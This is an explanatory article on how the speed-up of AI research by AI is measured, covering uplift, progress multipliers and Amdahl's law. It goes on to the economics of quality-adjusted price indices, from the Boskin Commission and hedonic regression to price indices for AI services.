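# Measuring how fast AI speeds up research, and the limits of quality-adjusted output measures

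## What it means to say that research has sped up

Research acceleration is an increase in the rate of research progress. It has drawn new attention since artificial intelligence (AI) companies began using their own systems to develop the next ones. If AI speeds up AI research, better systems arrive sooner and may speed up the research again. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs its own successor without human help. Companies and outside researchers now publish estimates of how large the speed-up already is, but they use similar names for different measures.

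AI research divides roughly into two kinds of work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes research scientists, who think up hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results, from research engineers, who write the code, keep the experiments running and fix what breaks. Both kinds of work need a great deal of computation. Training sets a model's internal numbers by running it over large amounts of data. Inference is running a finished model to answer questions or do work. Experimental computation goes to trial runs, which show researchers which ideas help. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models.

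Estimates of how much research has sped up at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, depend on what is measured. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet the company's public risk report of August described the speed-up of its research as significant but short of a doubling, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. It concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, though Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Even on METR's central figure, an eightfold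 rise in code per engineer accompanied only a doubling in the pace of progress, and both measurements could be accurate.

### Four claims under one name

The simplest claim is that AI does a larger share of the work. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. But if AI took exactly as long as the engineers it replaced, that share could rise to 100% without research getting any faster. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) therefore propose some metrics for the extent of automation and others for the rate of AI progress, and they warn that no single metric tracks either one perfectly.

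People may also finish their tasks faster. This is called uplift, meaning how much more a person or team gets done on stated tasks with AI than without it. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, when the company would have expected the work to take two to three days. The choice of tasks matters, however. A machine learning researcher at the workshop that Toner and colleagues report said that AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, but he was speaking of well-chosen tasks, and few people spend their whole working week on those.

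Speeding up research can also mean producing more output, such as code, experiments or papers. The extra output can include work that no one would have thought worth doing before. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge guessed that the work would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic lists it among the work that would not otherwise have happened. AI therefore didn't save the company four years, because the company had not thought the fixes worth that much of an engineer's time.

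None of this shows whether the field is advancing faster, which is a claim about what people know or what AI systems can do. A thousand experiments that confirm the same result greatly increase output but add very little to progress. The answer also depends on whose progress is measured. METR's estimate of a doubling concerns one company, and Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories.

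### Rates, productivity and scales

The inputs to research are people's time, computation for experiments and computation for running AI researchers. Research effort is these inputs combined into one quantity. Outputs are the countable products of research, such as code, papers and trained models. Progress is the change in whatever the research is meant to improve, such as a capability score. The rate of progress is progress per unit of time, and acceleration is a rise in that rate. Research productivity is progress divided by research effort, so it can fall even while progress accelerates. If a laboratory triples its effort and doubles its rate of progress, its research productivity falls by a third.

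Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it. Anthropic cites METR's measure of the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. The best Claude model managed about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and twelve hours a year after that. The yearly gain in minutes rose from 86 to 630, a steep acceleration, but the number of doublings per year fell from about four and a half to three, a slowdown. Three points are too few to establish a trend, and Anthropic's claim that the doubling time has shortened from seven months to four concerns a longer series.

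### The rate there would have been

Even if everyone agrees on the scale and that the rate of progress has doubled, AI may not be the cause. The company may have hired twice as many researchers or bought far more chips. The progress multiplier is meant to isolate AI's contribution. It is the rate of progress with AI help divided by the rate there would have been without it. The rate without AI is counterfactual, so it can only be estimated.

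The usual stand-in for the rate of progress without AI is the rate in some earlier period, which can mislead in either direction. Growth in staff and chips would have raised the rate even without AI, so the comparison can overstate AI's effect. But ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI may be maintaining a rate that would otherwise have fallen, and the comparison can then understate its effect. For example, if a laboratory's rate of progress stays level but would have halved without AI, its progress multiplier is two even though its progress has not accelerated.

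Anthropic's safety policy sets two conditions for "dramatic" acceleration, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the reason. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change at Anthropic, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it has lasted.

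Taken at face value, METR's two numbers mean that progress has gone from a rate of 1 to a rate of 2, and that AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the rate would be 1.2, so the progress multiplier is 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7, which is smaller than the twofold acceleration. Readers have to take even the 1.7 on trust, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also compared the past year with a period that included some AI help, since Anthropic's engineers had Claude's coding agent for the last eight months of the two years to October 2025. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research, in a post quoted in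 NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

### Why fast tasks make for slower projects

Much of the distance between uplift and progress comes from a piece of arithmetic that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Take a project of ten days, and let AI do eight of those days' work ten times faster. The eight days shrink to 0.8, the other two stay as they were, and the project takes 2.8 days. It runs about 3.6 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, then

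overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the two days of human work, so the speed-up cannot exceed five unless that work also shrinks. Those two days now make up 71% of the shortened project, so halving them would raise the overall speed-up to 5.6, whereas making the AI another ten times faster would raise it only to 4.8. Anthropic has already seen this effect, with human review becoming a bottleneck as engineers pushed more code.

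The law also makes the eightfold figure for code output look odd. Thomas Kwa, of METR, points out that if the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a ceiling. (The view is his own, and others at METR disagree with it.) For an engineer who used to spend half the day on other work, that ceiling is twice the old output, far below eightfold. Either AI has sped up the other work as well, or engineers now do much less of it, such as thinking and reviewing, for each line of code.

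Amdahl's law is weak as a forecast because it takes *p*, the share of the work that AI speeds up, as given. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe expected AI to take over an ever larger share; at 95%, the same tenfold speed-up yields a factor of 6.9 overall. In the "expanding pie" model, which Toner and colleagues also discuss, progress keeps creating a need for new kinds of human contribution, so the human share grows back as fast as AI reduces it. The participants did not resolve this disagreement, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data on automation would, because each camp can explain away the evidence that favours the other.

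Even if AI sped up every task that researchers do, progress would not speed up by the same factor, because researchers also need chips. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in her own name and without seeing the redacted material, estimates how much faster algorithms would have to improve for overall progress to double its pace. Capabilities grow because companies train with more computation and because better algorithms get more out of it. If each used to supply half of the growth and computation keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must go from supplying half of the old growth rate to one and a half times that rate, which means improving three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

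Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experimental computation. If the two matter equally and computation grows no faster than before, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which makes it four to nine times. Cotra thinks that today's figure is probably nearer ten, since faster progress also exhausts the easy ideas sooner. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls and interviews in which staff who use Anthropic's strongest internal model put their own uplift at about twelve on average. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* starts from the speed-up in labour instead, and estimates that labour running four times faster would make AI progress about 1.75 times faster, which is close to what Cotra's assumptions imply.

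The agreement between the two rough models is only mildly reassuring, because both depend on how much labour matters relative to experiments. If labour's weight were a third instead of a half, tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement would take 27 times the labour, so a twelvefold uplift would not be enough. But the same laboratory can have an uplift of ten and a progress multiplier of two in the same month, and that general point does not depend on the weights.

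### Money and quantity

Some measures of research effort start from spending, which depends on both the quantity a laboratory buys and the price it pays. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million renting chips in one year and $150 million in the next. If an hour on the same chip cost $2 in the first year and $1.50 in the second, the laboratory bought 50 million hours and then 100 million. Its computation grew by half in nominal terms (measured in each year's money) but doubled in real terms (measured as a quantity).

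A deflator is the price index that performs this conversion. If the index for a chip-hour is 100 in the first year and 75 in the second, $150 million of second-year spending is divided by 0.75 to give $200 million at first-year prices, twice what the laboratory began with. Salaries, by contrast, can rise. If the payroll grows from $10 million to $15 million while pay per researcher also grows by half, the laboratory employs as many people as before. Someone who only added up the laboratory's dollars would conclude that research effort had grown by 50%, when computation had doubled and labour had not changed.

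The example works because chips and researchers are of the same quality in both years. Had the second year's chip been twice as fast, dividing spending by the price of a chip-hour would have missed half of that year's computation. Every measure of research speed has the same difficulty, whether it starts from dollars, code or test scores, so each can be judged by what it holds fixed and what it lets vary. Lines of code per engineer per day hold the engineer and the day fixed but let the value of a line vary, which is why Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The computation needed to reach a set training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, holds performance fixed and lets the method vary. A capability score plotted against time holds the scale fixed but lets staff, chips and AI help all vary at once, so it can reveal an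 acceleration but cannot by itself yield a progress multiplier.

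## How price indices deal with products that change

Much of what households buy changes in quality from year to year, as chips do, and statistical offices have spent decades developing methods to separate those changes from changes in price.

A consumer price index (CPI) tracks what households pay for a representative basket of goods and services. Many economists want it to approximate a cost-of-living index, which compares the least a household would have to spend in each of two periods to be equally well off. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, point out that "equally well off" is hard to define when products have improved or new ones have appeared between the two periods.

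The usual definition of quality relies on a buyer's choice. *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change*, a draft chapter of the International Monetary Fund's manual on consumer prices, gives the example of an old and a new model on sale at $100 each. The buyer prefers the new one. The seller then cuts the price of the old model until the buyer has no preference between them. If that happens at $75, the new model is worth a third more to that buyer than the old one. Quality in this sense depends on what people would pay, and engineering measurements are only a guide to it.

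### Matched models and their replacements

The basic technique, the matched-model method, avoids the question of quality. A price collector records the exact specification of an item in a particular shop and returns every month to price the same item, so any difference is purely a change in price. This works well for bananas but badly for computers, because manufacturers keep replacing old models with better ones. Collectors who follow a model until it disappears end up pricing old stock, which shops may be discounting, and newer models enter the sample only as replacements.

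Once a model has gone, someone has to put a figure on the difference between it and its successor. Let *q* be the worth of the new model as a multiple of the worth of the old one. Then

quality-adjusted price ratio = (new model's price / old model's price) / *q*.

Suppose a computer costs $1,000 in year 1. In year 2 it sells for $800, and a new computer with twice the memory sells for $1,100. From the old computer in year 1 to the new one in year 2, the listed price rises by 10%, so the quality-adjusted price ratio is 1.1 divided by *q*, the new computer's quality relative to the old one's. The methods differ only in how they arrive at *q*.

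Direct comparison treats the two machines as equivalent, so *q* is 1 and the index rises by 10%. This is reasonable when only the model number has changed. But the IMF warns that repeatedly ignoring small quality improvements will overstate inflation.

The overlap method compares the two machines' prices in year 2, when both were on sale. The new one cost 1.375 times as much as the old one, so *q* is 1.375 and the index falls by 20%. Matching the old computer with itself gives the same answer, since its price fell from $1,000 to $800. The method assumes that the $300 gap between the machines is exactly what the extra memory is worth. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), a report to the US Senate on the American CPI, suggests checking this assumption against market shares. If many buyers switch to the new machine at $1,100, they must think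 the extra memory is worth more than $300, so the true fall in price is greater than 20%.

Now suppose the old computer had left the market before year 2. Without an overlap price, a statistician may link the new computer to the old one and attribute the whole $100 difference to quality. Then *q* is 1.1, and the index shows no change. The index tracks the new computer's price from then on, but it omits the price fall that came with the changeover.

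It is usually better to use imputation, which assumes that the missing computer's price would have moved like the prices of similar computers. If those fell by 15%, the old machine would have cost $850, which makes *q* about 1.29. Makers often change their prices when they change models, so the IMF describes a refinement that uses only the price changes of other models that were also just replaced.

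| Method | Assumed worth of the new computer (old one = 1) | Recorded price change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 1.00 | +10% |
| Linking without an overlap | 1.10 | 0% |
| Imputation, if similar computers fell by 15% | 1.29 | −15% |
| Overlap | 1.38 | −20% |
| Hedonic adjustment, coefficient of 0.5 | 1.41 | −22% |

If a laboratory spent the same amount on computers in both years, direct comparison would show that it bought 9% less computing in the second year. For the same purchases, the hedonic adjustment, which uses a statistical estimate of the value of memory, would show that it bought 29% more.

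Statisticians can also estimate the value of an improvement directly. In an example from the Statistics Bureau of Japan, a product costs ¥2,400,000 and a feature is available as an option for ¥200,000. Its successor costs ¥2,550,000 and includes the feature as standard. The bureau counts half of the option's price as an improvement in quality and records a price rise of 2%. If it had counted the full price, it would have recorded a fall of about 2%. Counting less than the full price can be justified because some buyers would not have paid for the option, but in this example the fraction chosen determines whether the measured price rises or falls.

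### Estimating what each characteristic is worth

Hedonic regression replaces such judgements with an estimate from many products at once. It treats a computer as a bundle of characteristics, such as memory and processor speed, and asks how prices vary with them. Jack Triplett, an economist who worked on US government statistics, writes the general relation as *P* = *h*(*c*), where *P* stands for the prices of different models and *c* for their characteristics. He credits a study by Zvi Griliches with starting the modern literature. A common form is

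ln *p*ᵢₜ = *α* + Σₖ *β*ₖ ln *x*ᵢₖ + Σₜ *δ*ₜ *D*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ.

Here *p*ᵢₜ is the price of model *i* in year *t*, and *x*ᵢₖ is the amount of characteristic *k* that the model has. Each coefficient *β*ₖ is an elasticity, the percentage by which the price rises when that characteristic increases by 1%. The time dummy *D*ₜ equals 1 for prices from year *t* and 0 for all others, and the first year has no dummy. The coefficient *δ*ₜ therefore measures how far prices have moved since the first year for a computer with unchanged characteristics, and e raised to the power *δ*ₜ is the price index. The last term, *ε*ᵢₜ, is the variation in price that the characteristics and the year do not explain.

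If memory is the only characteristic and its coefficient is 0.5, doubling the memory multiplies the price by 2 to the power 0.5, or 1.41. Dividing the new computer's $1,100 by 1.41 gives $778, which is 22% below the old computer's $1,000. A regression that held the coefficient at 0.5 and weighted the two machines on sale in year 2 equally would combine this fall with the old computer's 20% fall and give a price drop of about 21%.

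The coefficient of 0.5 has to come from a larger sample. With only the three prices in the example, the regression would fit them exactly with a coefficient of 0.46 and give the same 20% as the overlap method. Hedonic regression improves on overlap pricing only when it uses data on many other models. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the American CPI, requires at least 100 observations with enough variation among them.

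These adjustments can greatly change an index. In the CPI, the price of a computer fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, as the blog Conversable Economist explains, though buyers' bills did not fall that far. The figure is for a computer with the characteristics of a standard 2005 machine, which few people still wanted in 2018. An objection in the same post is that hedonic adjustment concentrates on what producers put into a product and does not directly measure what buyers get out of it. Bresnahan and Gordon raised a similar doubt in 1996. Much of the measured improvement in computers was speed and memory that increasingly complex software then used up, so the index may have credited users with gains they barely noticed. Economists have nevertheless begun to adjust the prices of AI services for quality. In *Is Software Eating the World*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) divide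 the observed price by an index of capability.

### Whose basket to price

Even when every price is right, the index depends on how much weight each price gets. The laboratory in the earlier example went from 50 million chip-hours at $2 each to 100 million at $1.50, while the cost of its unchanged staff rose from $10 million to $15 million.

A Laspeyres index compares the cost of the first year's purchases at each year's prices. They cost $110 million at first-year prices and $90 million at second-year prices, a fall of 18%. A Paasche index does the same for the second year's purchases, which cost $210 million at first-year prices and $165 million at second-year prices, a fall of 21%. The two differ because the laboratory bought more of what had become cheaper, and the Laspeyres index doesn't reflect that change. Households also change what they buy, for example by switching to chicken when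 beef becomes more expensive. A Laspeyres index therefore tends to overstate the rise in the cost of living, as Bresnahan and Gordon explain, and a Paasche index tends to understate it.

A Fisher index is the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indices, the square root of their product. For the laboratory, it shows prices falling by just under 20%. Since total spending rose by half, this implies that the laboratory's real purchases grew by 87%, compared with 83% under the Laspeyres index and 91% under the Paasche index. Economists favour the Fisher index and a few close relatives, which they call superlative indices, because they account for substitution without requiring estimates of buyers' tastes.

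Baskets also go out of date. Until 1998, the American CPI relied on spending patterns from 1982–84. A chained index compares only neighbouring periods, with up-to-date weights for each comparison, and multiplies the results together. From 2000 to 2006, the BLS's chained index rose 0.38 percentage points a year more slowly than its main index (Gordon 2006, *The Boskin Commission Report*). But if prices fluctuate and then return to their starting levels, a chained index may not return to its own. Superlative indices also need data on current purchases, which arrive late, so the Boskin Commission wanted the BLS to publish a second, annual index that it could keep revising.

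### The price of light

Small errors each time one product replaces another can add up to an enormous error over a long period. Nordhaus, in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality*, used lighting to show this because people have always wanted roughly the same thing from a lamp. He estimated the price of light itself rather than the prices of candles, gas and electricity. The unit is the lumen-hour, the light a one-lumen source gives in an hour.

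HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* uses his figures to show large gains in efficiency. An early town gas lamp gave about a quarter of a lumen per watt, an electric bulb of 1883 gave 2.6, and a compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 gave 68. A conventional index follows the price of a fuel until households abandon it and then links in the next one, so it misses any gain that comes from the switch itself, just as with the vanished computer.

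Nordhaus concluded that conventional indices had overstated the rise in the price of light since the early nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600. A bias of just under 4% a year is enough to produce an error that large over about 190 years, if it always runs in the same direction.

Nordhaus measured the price of light rather than the benefit from it, and the lumen-hour is an imperfect measure of what people gained. It leaves out the time households saved by no longer trimming wicks and cleaning lamps, which Bresnahan and Gordon would count as part of the benefit. But as the price fell a thousandfold, people also put light to less valuable uses, so the average lumen was worth less to them than the first few.

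The more serious objection is to generalising from light to other goods. Raw foods, for example, have changed little in quality while their prices have risen many times over. Bresnahan and Gordon describe a thought experiment in which people choose whether to spend $1,000 on goods from the Sears mail-order catalogue of 1893 or that of 1993. Official indices put 1993 prices at more than ten times 1893 prices. Bresnahan and Gordon think most people would judge that the cost of a given standard of living had risen only three, five or seven times. That still implies a considerable bias in the indices, but a much smaller one than for lighting.

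Gordon argues that even a moderate bias gives implausible results when economists extend it too far back. The economist Charles Hulten had objected that Nordhaus's conjectures about the long-run bias in the whole CPI would make people in 1800 implausibly poor. Gordon carried the calculation back to 1569, the year the painter Pieter Brueghel the Elder died. With a constant bias of 1.5% a year, the median annual income would have been $5.60 in modern prices, enough for less than an ounce of potatoes a day and nothing else. The well-fed burghers in Brueghel's paintings clearly lived better than that. This doesn't contradict the estimate for lighting, but the overall bias must at some time have been much smaller, or even negative.

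### The Boskin Commission

The US Senate Finance Committee appointed the Boskin Commission in 1995 to find out how far the CPI overstated inflation. Social Security pensions rise each year with the CPI, so any overstatement increased public spending. The commission's best estimate of the overstatement was 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6.

Gordon, a member, sets out the components. Substitution between broad categories, such as apples and bananas, accounted for 0.15 points, and substitution within them, such as one kind of apple for another, for 0.25. Shoppers' move to discount stores added 0.10. The remaining 0.60 points, more than half of the total, came from quality change and new products.

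The commission arrived at that 0.60 by dividing the CPI into 27 categories, estimating a bias for each and weighting the results by households' spending. It found no reason to assume any bias in eight categories, but put the bias at 5.6% a year for appliances and electronics. It compared the CPI with independent price data where it had them, and otherwise often extrapolated from related products. Some of its figures were guesses. For food, it supposed that the greater variety and convenience of a modern supermarket were worth 10% more to a shopper than what was available 30 years earlier, or 20% more for fresh produce, which works out to 0.3% and 0.6% a year.

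It had much firmer evidence that new products entered the index late. Room air conditioners were widely on sale in 1951 but did not enter the CPI until 1964. Video recorders cost about $1,000 in the late 1970s and $200 by the mid-1980s, yet the BLS added them only in 1987, so the index missed most of the fall in price.

Few critics disputed the figures for substitution, but they challenged those for quality from both sides. BLS staff answered that the agency already made large quality adjustments, which Moulton and Moses (1997) tried to measure in *Addressing the Quality Change Issue in the Consumer Price Index*. The New York Review of Books reported that some economists thought the BLS might even be overstating improvements. But Gordon notes that 1.65 of the 1.76 percentage points in Moulton and Moses's total came from linking one item to another, as when a blue raincoat replaces a black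 one, without anyone judging which was better. The total also falls to 0.3 points without pairs whose implied quality differences exceed 100%. The size of the adjustments alone is therefore poor evidence that they captured real changes in quality.

Other critics objected to the guesswork. The commission replied that assuming zero bias for an unstudied product is also a guess, and a worse one if related products show a bias. That reply is fair if quality usually improves, but Gordon's own later research showed that it does not always improve. He compared hedonic and matched-model indices for women's dresses in Sears catalogues from 1914 to 1988. The matched-model index, the usual method, understated inflation, rising 2.9 percentage points a year more slowly than the hedonic index. Sellers had raised their prices when they changed models, and matching missed those increases. Gordon also judged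 that the quality of the dresses had declined.

With that work and similar findings on rents, Gordon cut the commission's figure for quality and new products from about 0.6 points to 0.4. But he raised the total bias for 1995–96 to between 1.2 and 1.3, because the chained index had shown that substitution between categories mattered far more than the commission thought. The original 1.1 was therefore fairly close to the revised total only because one component had been too high and another too low. By 2006 Gordon put the remaining bias at about 0.8 points a year, or at least 1.0 with a proper allowance for new products and longer lives. Former commission members had given similar figures, between 0.73 and 0.9, to the US Congress's audit office in 2000, according to the GAO's *Consumer Price Index*.

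### Products with no predecessor

A new computer can be compared with an older one, but the first antibiotic had no comparable predecessor. A fixed-basket index can ignore such a product because it was not in the basket, but a cost-of-living index has to account for it because the product has made people better off.

In 1940, John Hicks proposed treating a new product's price in the period before it existed as its reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. The product's arrival then appears in the index as a fall from the reservation price to the actual price. Buyers gain the consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay, added up over every unit they bought.

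Nobody observes a reservation price, so economists have to extend a demand curve, which relates sales to price, from the prices at which people bought the product to the price at which they would have stopped. Suppose a new product sells a million units at $100 each, and that near this price a 1% rise cuts sales by 2%. If the demand curve is a straight line, sales reach zero at $150, and the surplus is $25 million. If instead a 1% rise always cuts sales by 2%, sales never quite reach zero, so there is no finite reservation price, and the surplus is $100 million. The second surplus is four times the first, although both curves fit the observed sales equally well.

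Jerry Hausman made the best-known estimate, for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal that General Mills launched in 1989. He used supermarket sales in several American cities to estimate how readily buyers switched between brands, and he put the reservation price at about twice the actual price. He concluded that the CPI might be overstating the price of cereal by 20% to 25% because it didn't account for new brands.

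Critics questioned whether buyers were attached enough to one brand for new flavours of cereal to produce such a large gain. Hausman needed price changes unrelated to demand, so he assumed that price movements shared by several cities reflected costs. Timothy Bresnahan objected that a national advertising campaign can raise demand and prices in every city at once. Buyers then seem less sensitive to price than they are, which inflates the estimates of both the reservation price and the surplus. Another weakness is that the estimate depends on the shape of the demand curve at prices far above any that shoppers had faced.

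Some new products may also owe their success to marketing. Bresnahan and Gordon mention painkillers that seem to be trivial recombinations of existing ingredients but still win a large share of the market. An economist will find a benefit if he or she trusts the sales figures, but none if he or she looks for a need that earlier painkillers did not meet.

Methods for valuing new products work worst for the innovations that change people's lives the most. The Boskin Commission accepted Hicks's theory but did not estimate the surplus from any new product, and Hausman and Nordhaus criticised it for this caution. The IMF, which advises statistical offices, considers the tools for estimating reservation prices neither well developed nor practical for regular use. Hedonic regression doesn't solve this problem, because it can value more of a known characteristic but not a completely new one, which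 has no past prices. Bresnahan and Gordon add that hedonic regression captures the full benefit of a new product only if existing products are almost perfect substitutes for it.

### What the methods assume

Quality adjustment requires products that recur or overlap, measurable characteristics, prices that reflect what buyers think a product is worth, and fairly stable tastes. Consumer goods only partly meet these conditions, and research results meet them even less well.

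If a product never recurs, its price cannot be matched across periods. The IMF mentions goods and services made to each customer's specification, which have no price in any other month. A period when the old and new products are both on sale can substitute for recurrence, but only if both sell at ordinary prices. Often they don't, because sellers discount old models to clear them and charge extra for new ones while the keenest buyers are still waiting.

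Some characteristics, such as memory, are easy to measure, but style, reliability and ease of use are harder. Statisticians must also decide what counts as the product. Until 1997 the American CPI priced the inputs to hospital care, such as a day in hospital, so if surgeons learned to send patients home sooner after the same operation, the index missed the saving. The BLS then began to price whole treatments for particular diseases. It had made the same change to its producer price index in 1992, and over the next four years that index rose 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly than the CPI's hospital component. Even the revised measure did not explicitly adjust for advances in medical technology.

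Prices reflect buyers' valuations only when buyers know their options and are free to choose among them. The IMF notes that identical goods sell at different prices because people do not know where to find the cheaper one, sellers charge some customers more than others, and governments control some prices. A product's value to its buyer can also differ from its value to everyone else. Legally required pollution controls on cars, for example, make the air cleaner, but this mostly benefits people other than the driver who pays for them. The BLS treated these controls as a quality improvement from 1971, but in 1999 it began to treat their cost as a price increase.

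Finally, a price difference may reflect a change in buyers' tastes rather than a change in the product. Bresnahan and Gordon observe that when fashion moves from high hemlines to low ones and back, a naive calculation records a gain each time, although nobody ends up better off. Over longer periods, products themselves change what people want. Someone in a suburb would pay a great deal to keep a car, but their grandparents may have lived within walking distance of the shops and not missed having one. Bresnahan and Gordon call it an analytical error to treat tastes as fixed over decades, the timescale on which the largest gains in quality build up.

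## Quality-adjusted prices for AI services

AI services look well suited to quality adjustment. Companies sell access to their models through application programming interfaces (APIs) at a posted price per million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Old and new models are often on sale together, and each has benchmark scores. These services are also a growing input to research. A laboratory that pays for AI agents to write code and run experiments is buying a kind of labour, and it needs a price index to work out how much of that labour each dollar bought.

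### The cheapest way to reach a given score

The simplest index follows the cost of reaching one fixed benchmark score. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the lowest token prices that the website Artificial Analysis listed between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (real problems from software projects). This gave the cost of running each model through the whole test. For each benchmark they then estimated

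ln(cost of the test) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × logit(score) + *β*₂ × time + error.

The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores have little room to move. The equation is a hedonic regression with the score as its only characteristic and a steady trend in place of separate time dummies. If *β*₂ is −1.6 a year, the cost of a given score falls to about a fifth of its level each year, because *e*^−1.6 is about 0.2.

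The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. In these estimates, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on the mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as five to ten times a year. On the software benchmark, the cost fell 4.7-fold a year, but this estimate uses only 13 observations, and its interval runs from a rise in cost to a 32-fold fall. When every model is included, the annual falls shrink to 3.8-fold for science, 7.0-fold for mathematics and 1.6-fold for software.

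Cheaper chips, competition and better algorithms all contributed to the fall in prices. To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. The price of the best of these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year on the science questions and 4.7 on the mathematics. Dividing by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware leaves 3.2 and 3.3, which is the basis for the paper's estimate that algorithms cut prices threefold each year. "Algorithms" here covers every technical gain outside hardware, including better training data.

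The hardware divisor is based on a 30% yearly fall in the cost of a given amount of computing. But the source that Gundlach and colleagues cite is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, which would mean that cost falls by only 23%, leaving a gain of about 3.5-fold a year after hardware improvements are removed. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, since the interval on the science questions runs from 1.5 to 6.8. The choice of models matters more. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the hardware gain alone. The threefold estimate therefore describes the models that are cheapest for their score, and it would include any change in the profit margins of the companies that host them. Models of research speed nevertheless use it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the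 Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives it half of the total weight in an estimate of how fast AI becomes more efficient.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, had found much faster falls by looking at token prices alone. On six benchmarks, the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. For GPT-4's level on science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 scored 33% and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, while Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12 in December 2024. Those two prices imply a 27-fold fall each year. Epoch's fitted trend is steeper because it starts above the first price and ends below the last. Epoch cautions that the fastest falls were recent and may not continue.

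Gundlach and colleagues say the gap arises mostly because they counted tokens, started a year or more later and included many more models. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, can have a lower price per token and still cost more per question. The rate of decline also varies with the level of performance. On the science questions, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. In a forum post, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, three ways of fitting a trend line to the same coding results give halving times of 2.4, 1.4 and 1.0 months. Over a year, the first means a 31-fold fall and the last a fall of more than 3,000-fold.

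Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model on their benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, even as reaching a fixed score became cheaper. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, that improvement costs ten times as much to run. On the science questions, holding cost fixed roughly halved the yearly improvement among models on the cost frontier. It made no difference among the seven record-setting models, though that is a very small sample.

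The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that something similar has happened with long software tasks. He estimates that over seven years, model size grew 4,000-fold and tokens per task grew about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains have offset some of the added cost, but he thinks the cost of the best performance has plausibly also grown exponentially. AI laboratories do much of their work with their strongest models, so the price they face may be closer to the cost of the best performance than to the falling price of matching an old score.

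### An index for the whole market

A deflator for AI services has to cover everything on sale as well as the bargains. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, assembled 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from February 2024 to August 2026. No single benchmark covers so many models, so Zhu estimated one capability number per model, *θ*, from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, which was possible for 782 models:

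logit(score) = *a* × (*θ* − *d*) + error.

Here *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Ten benchmarks with enough scores from both older and newer models serve as anchors that put the generations on one scale. Capability is then used as a measure of quality in a hedonic regression, as memory was for computers. Zhu re-estimates the regression over successive 13-month windows because the premium that sellers charge for capability changes over time.

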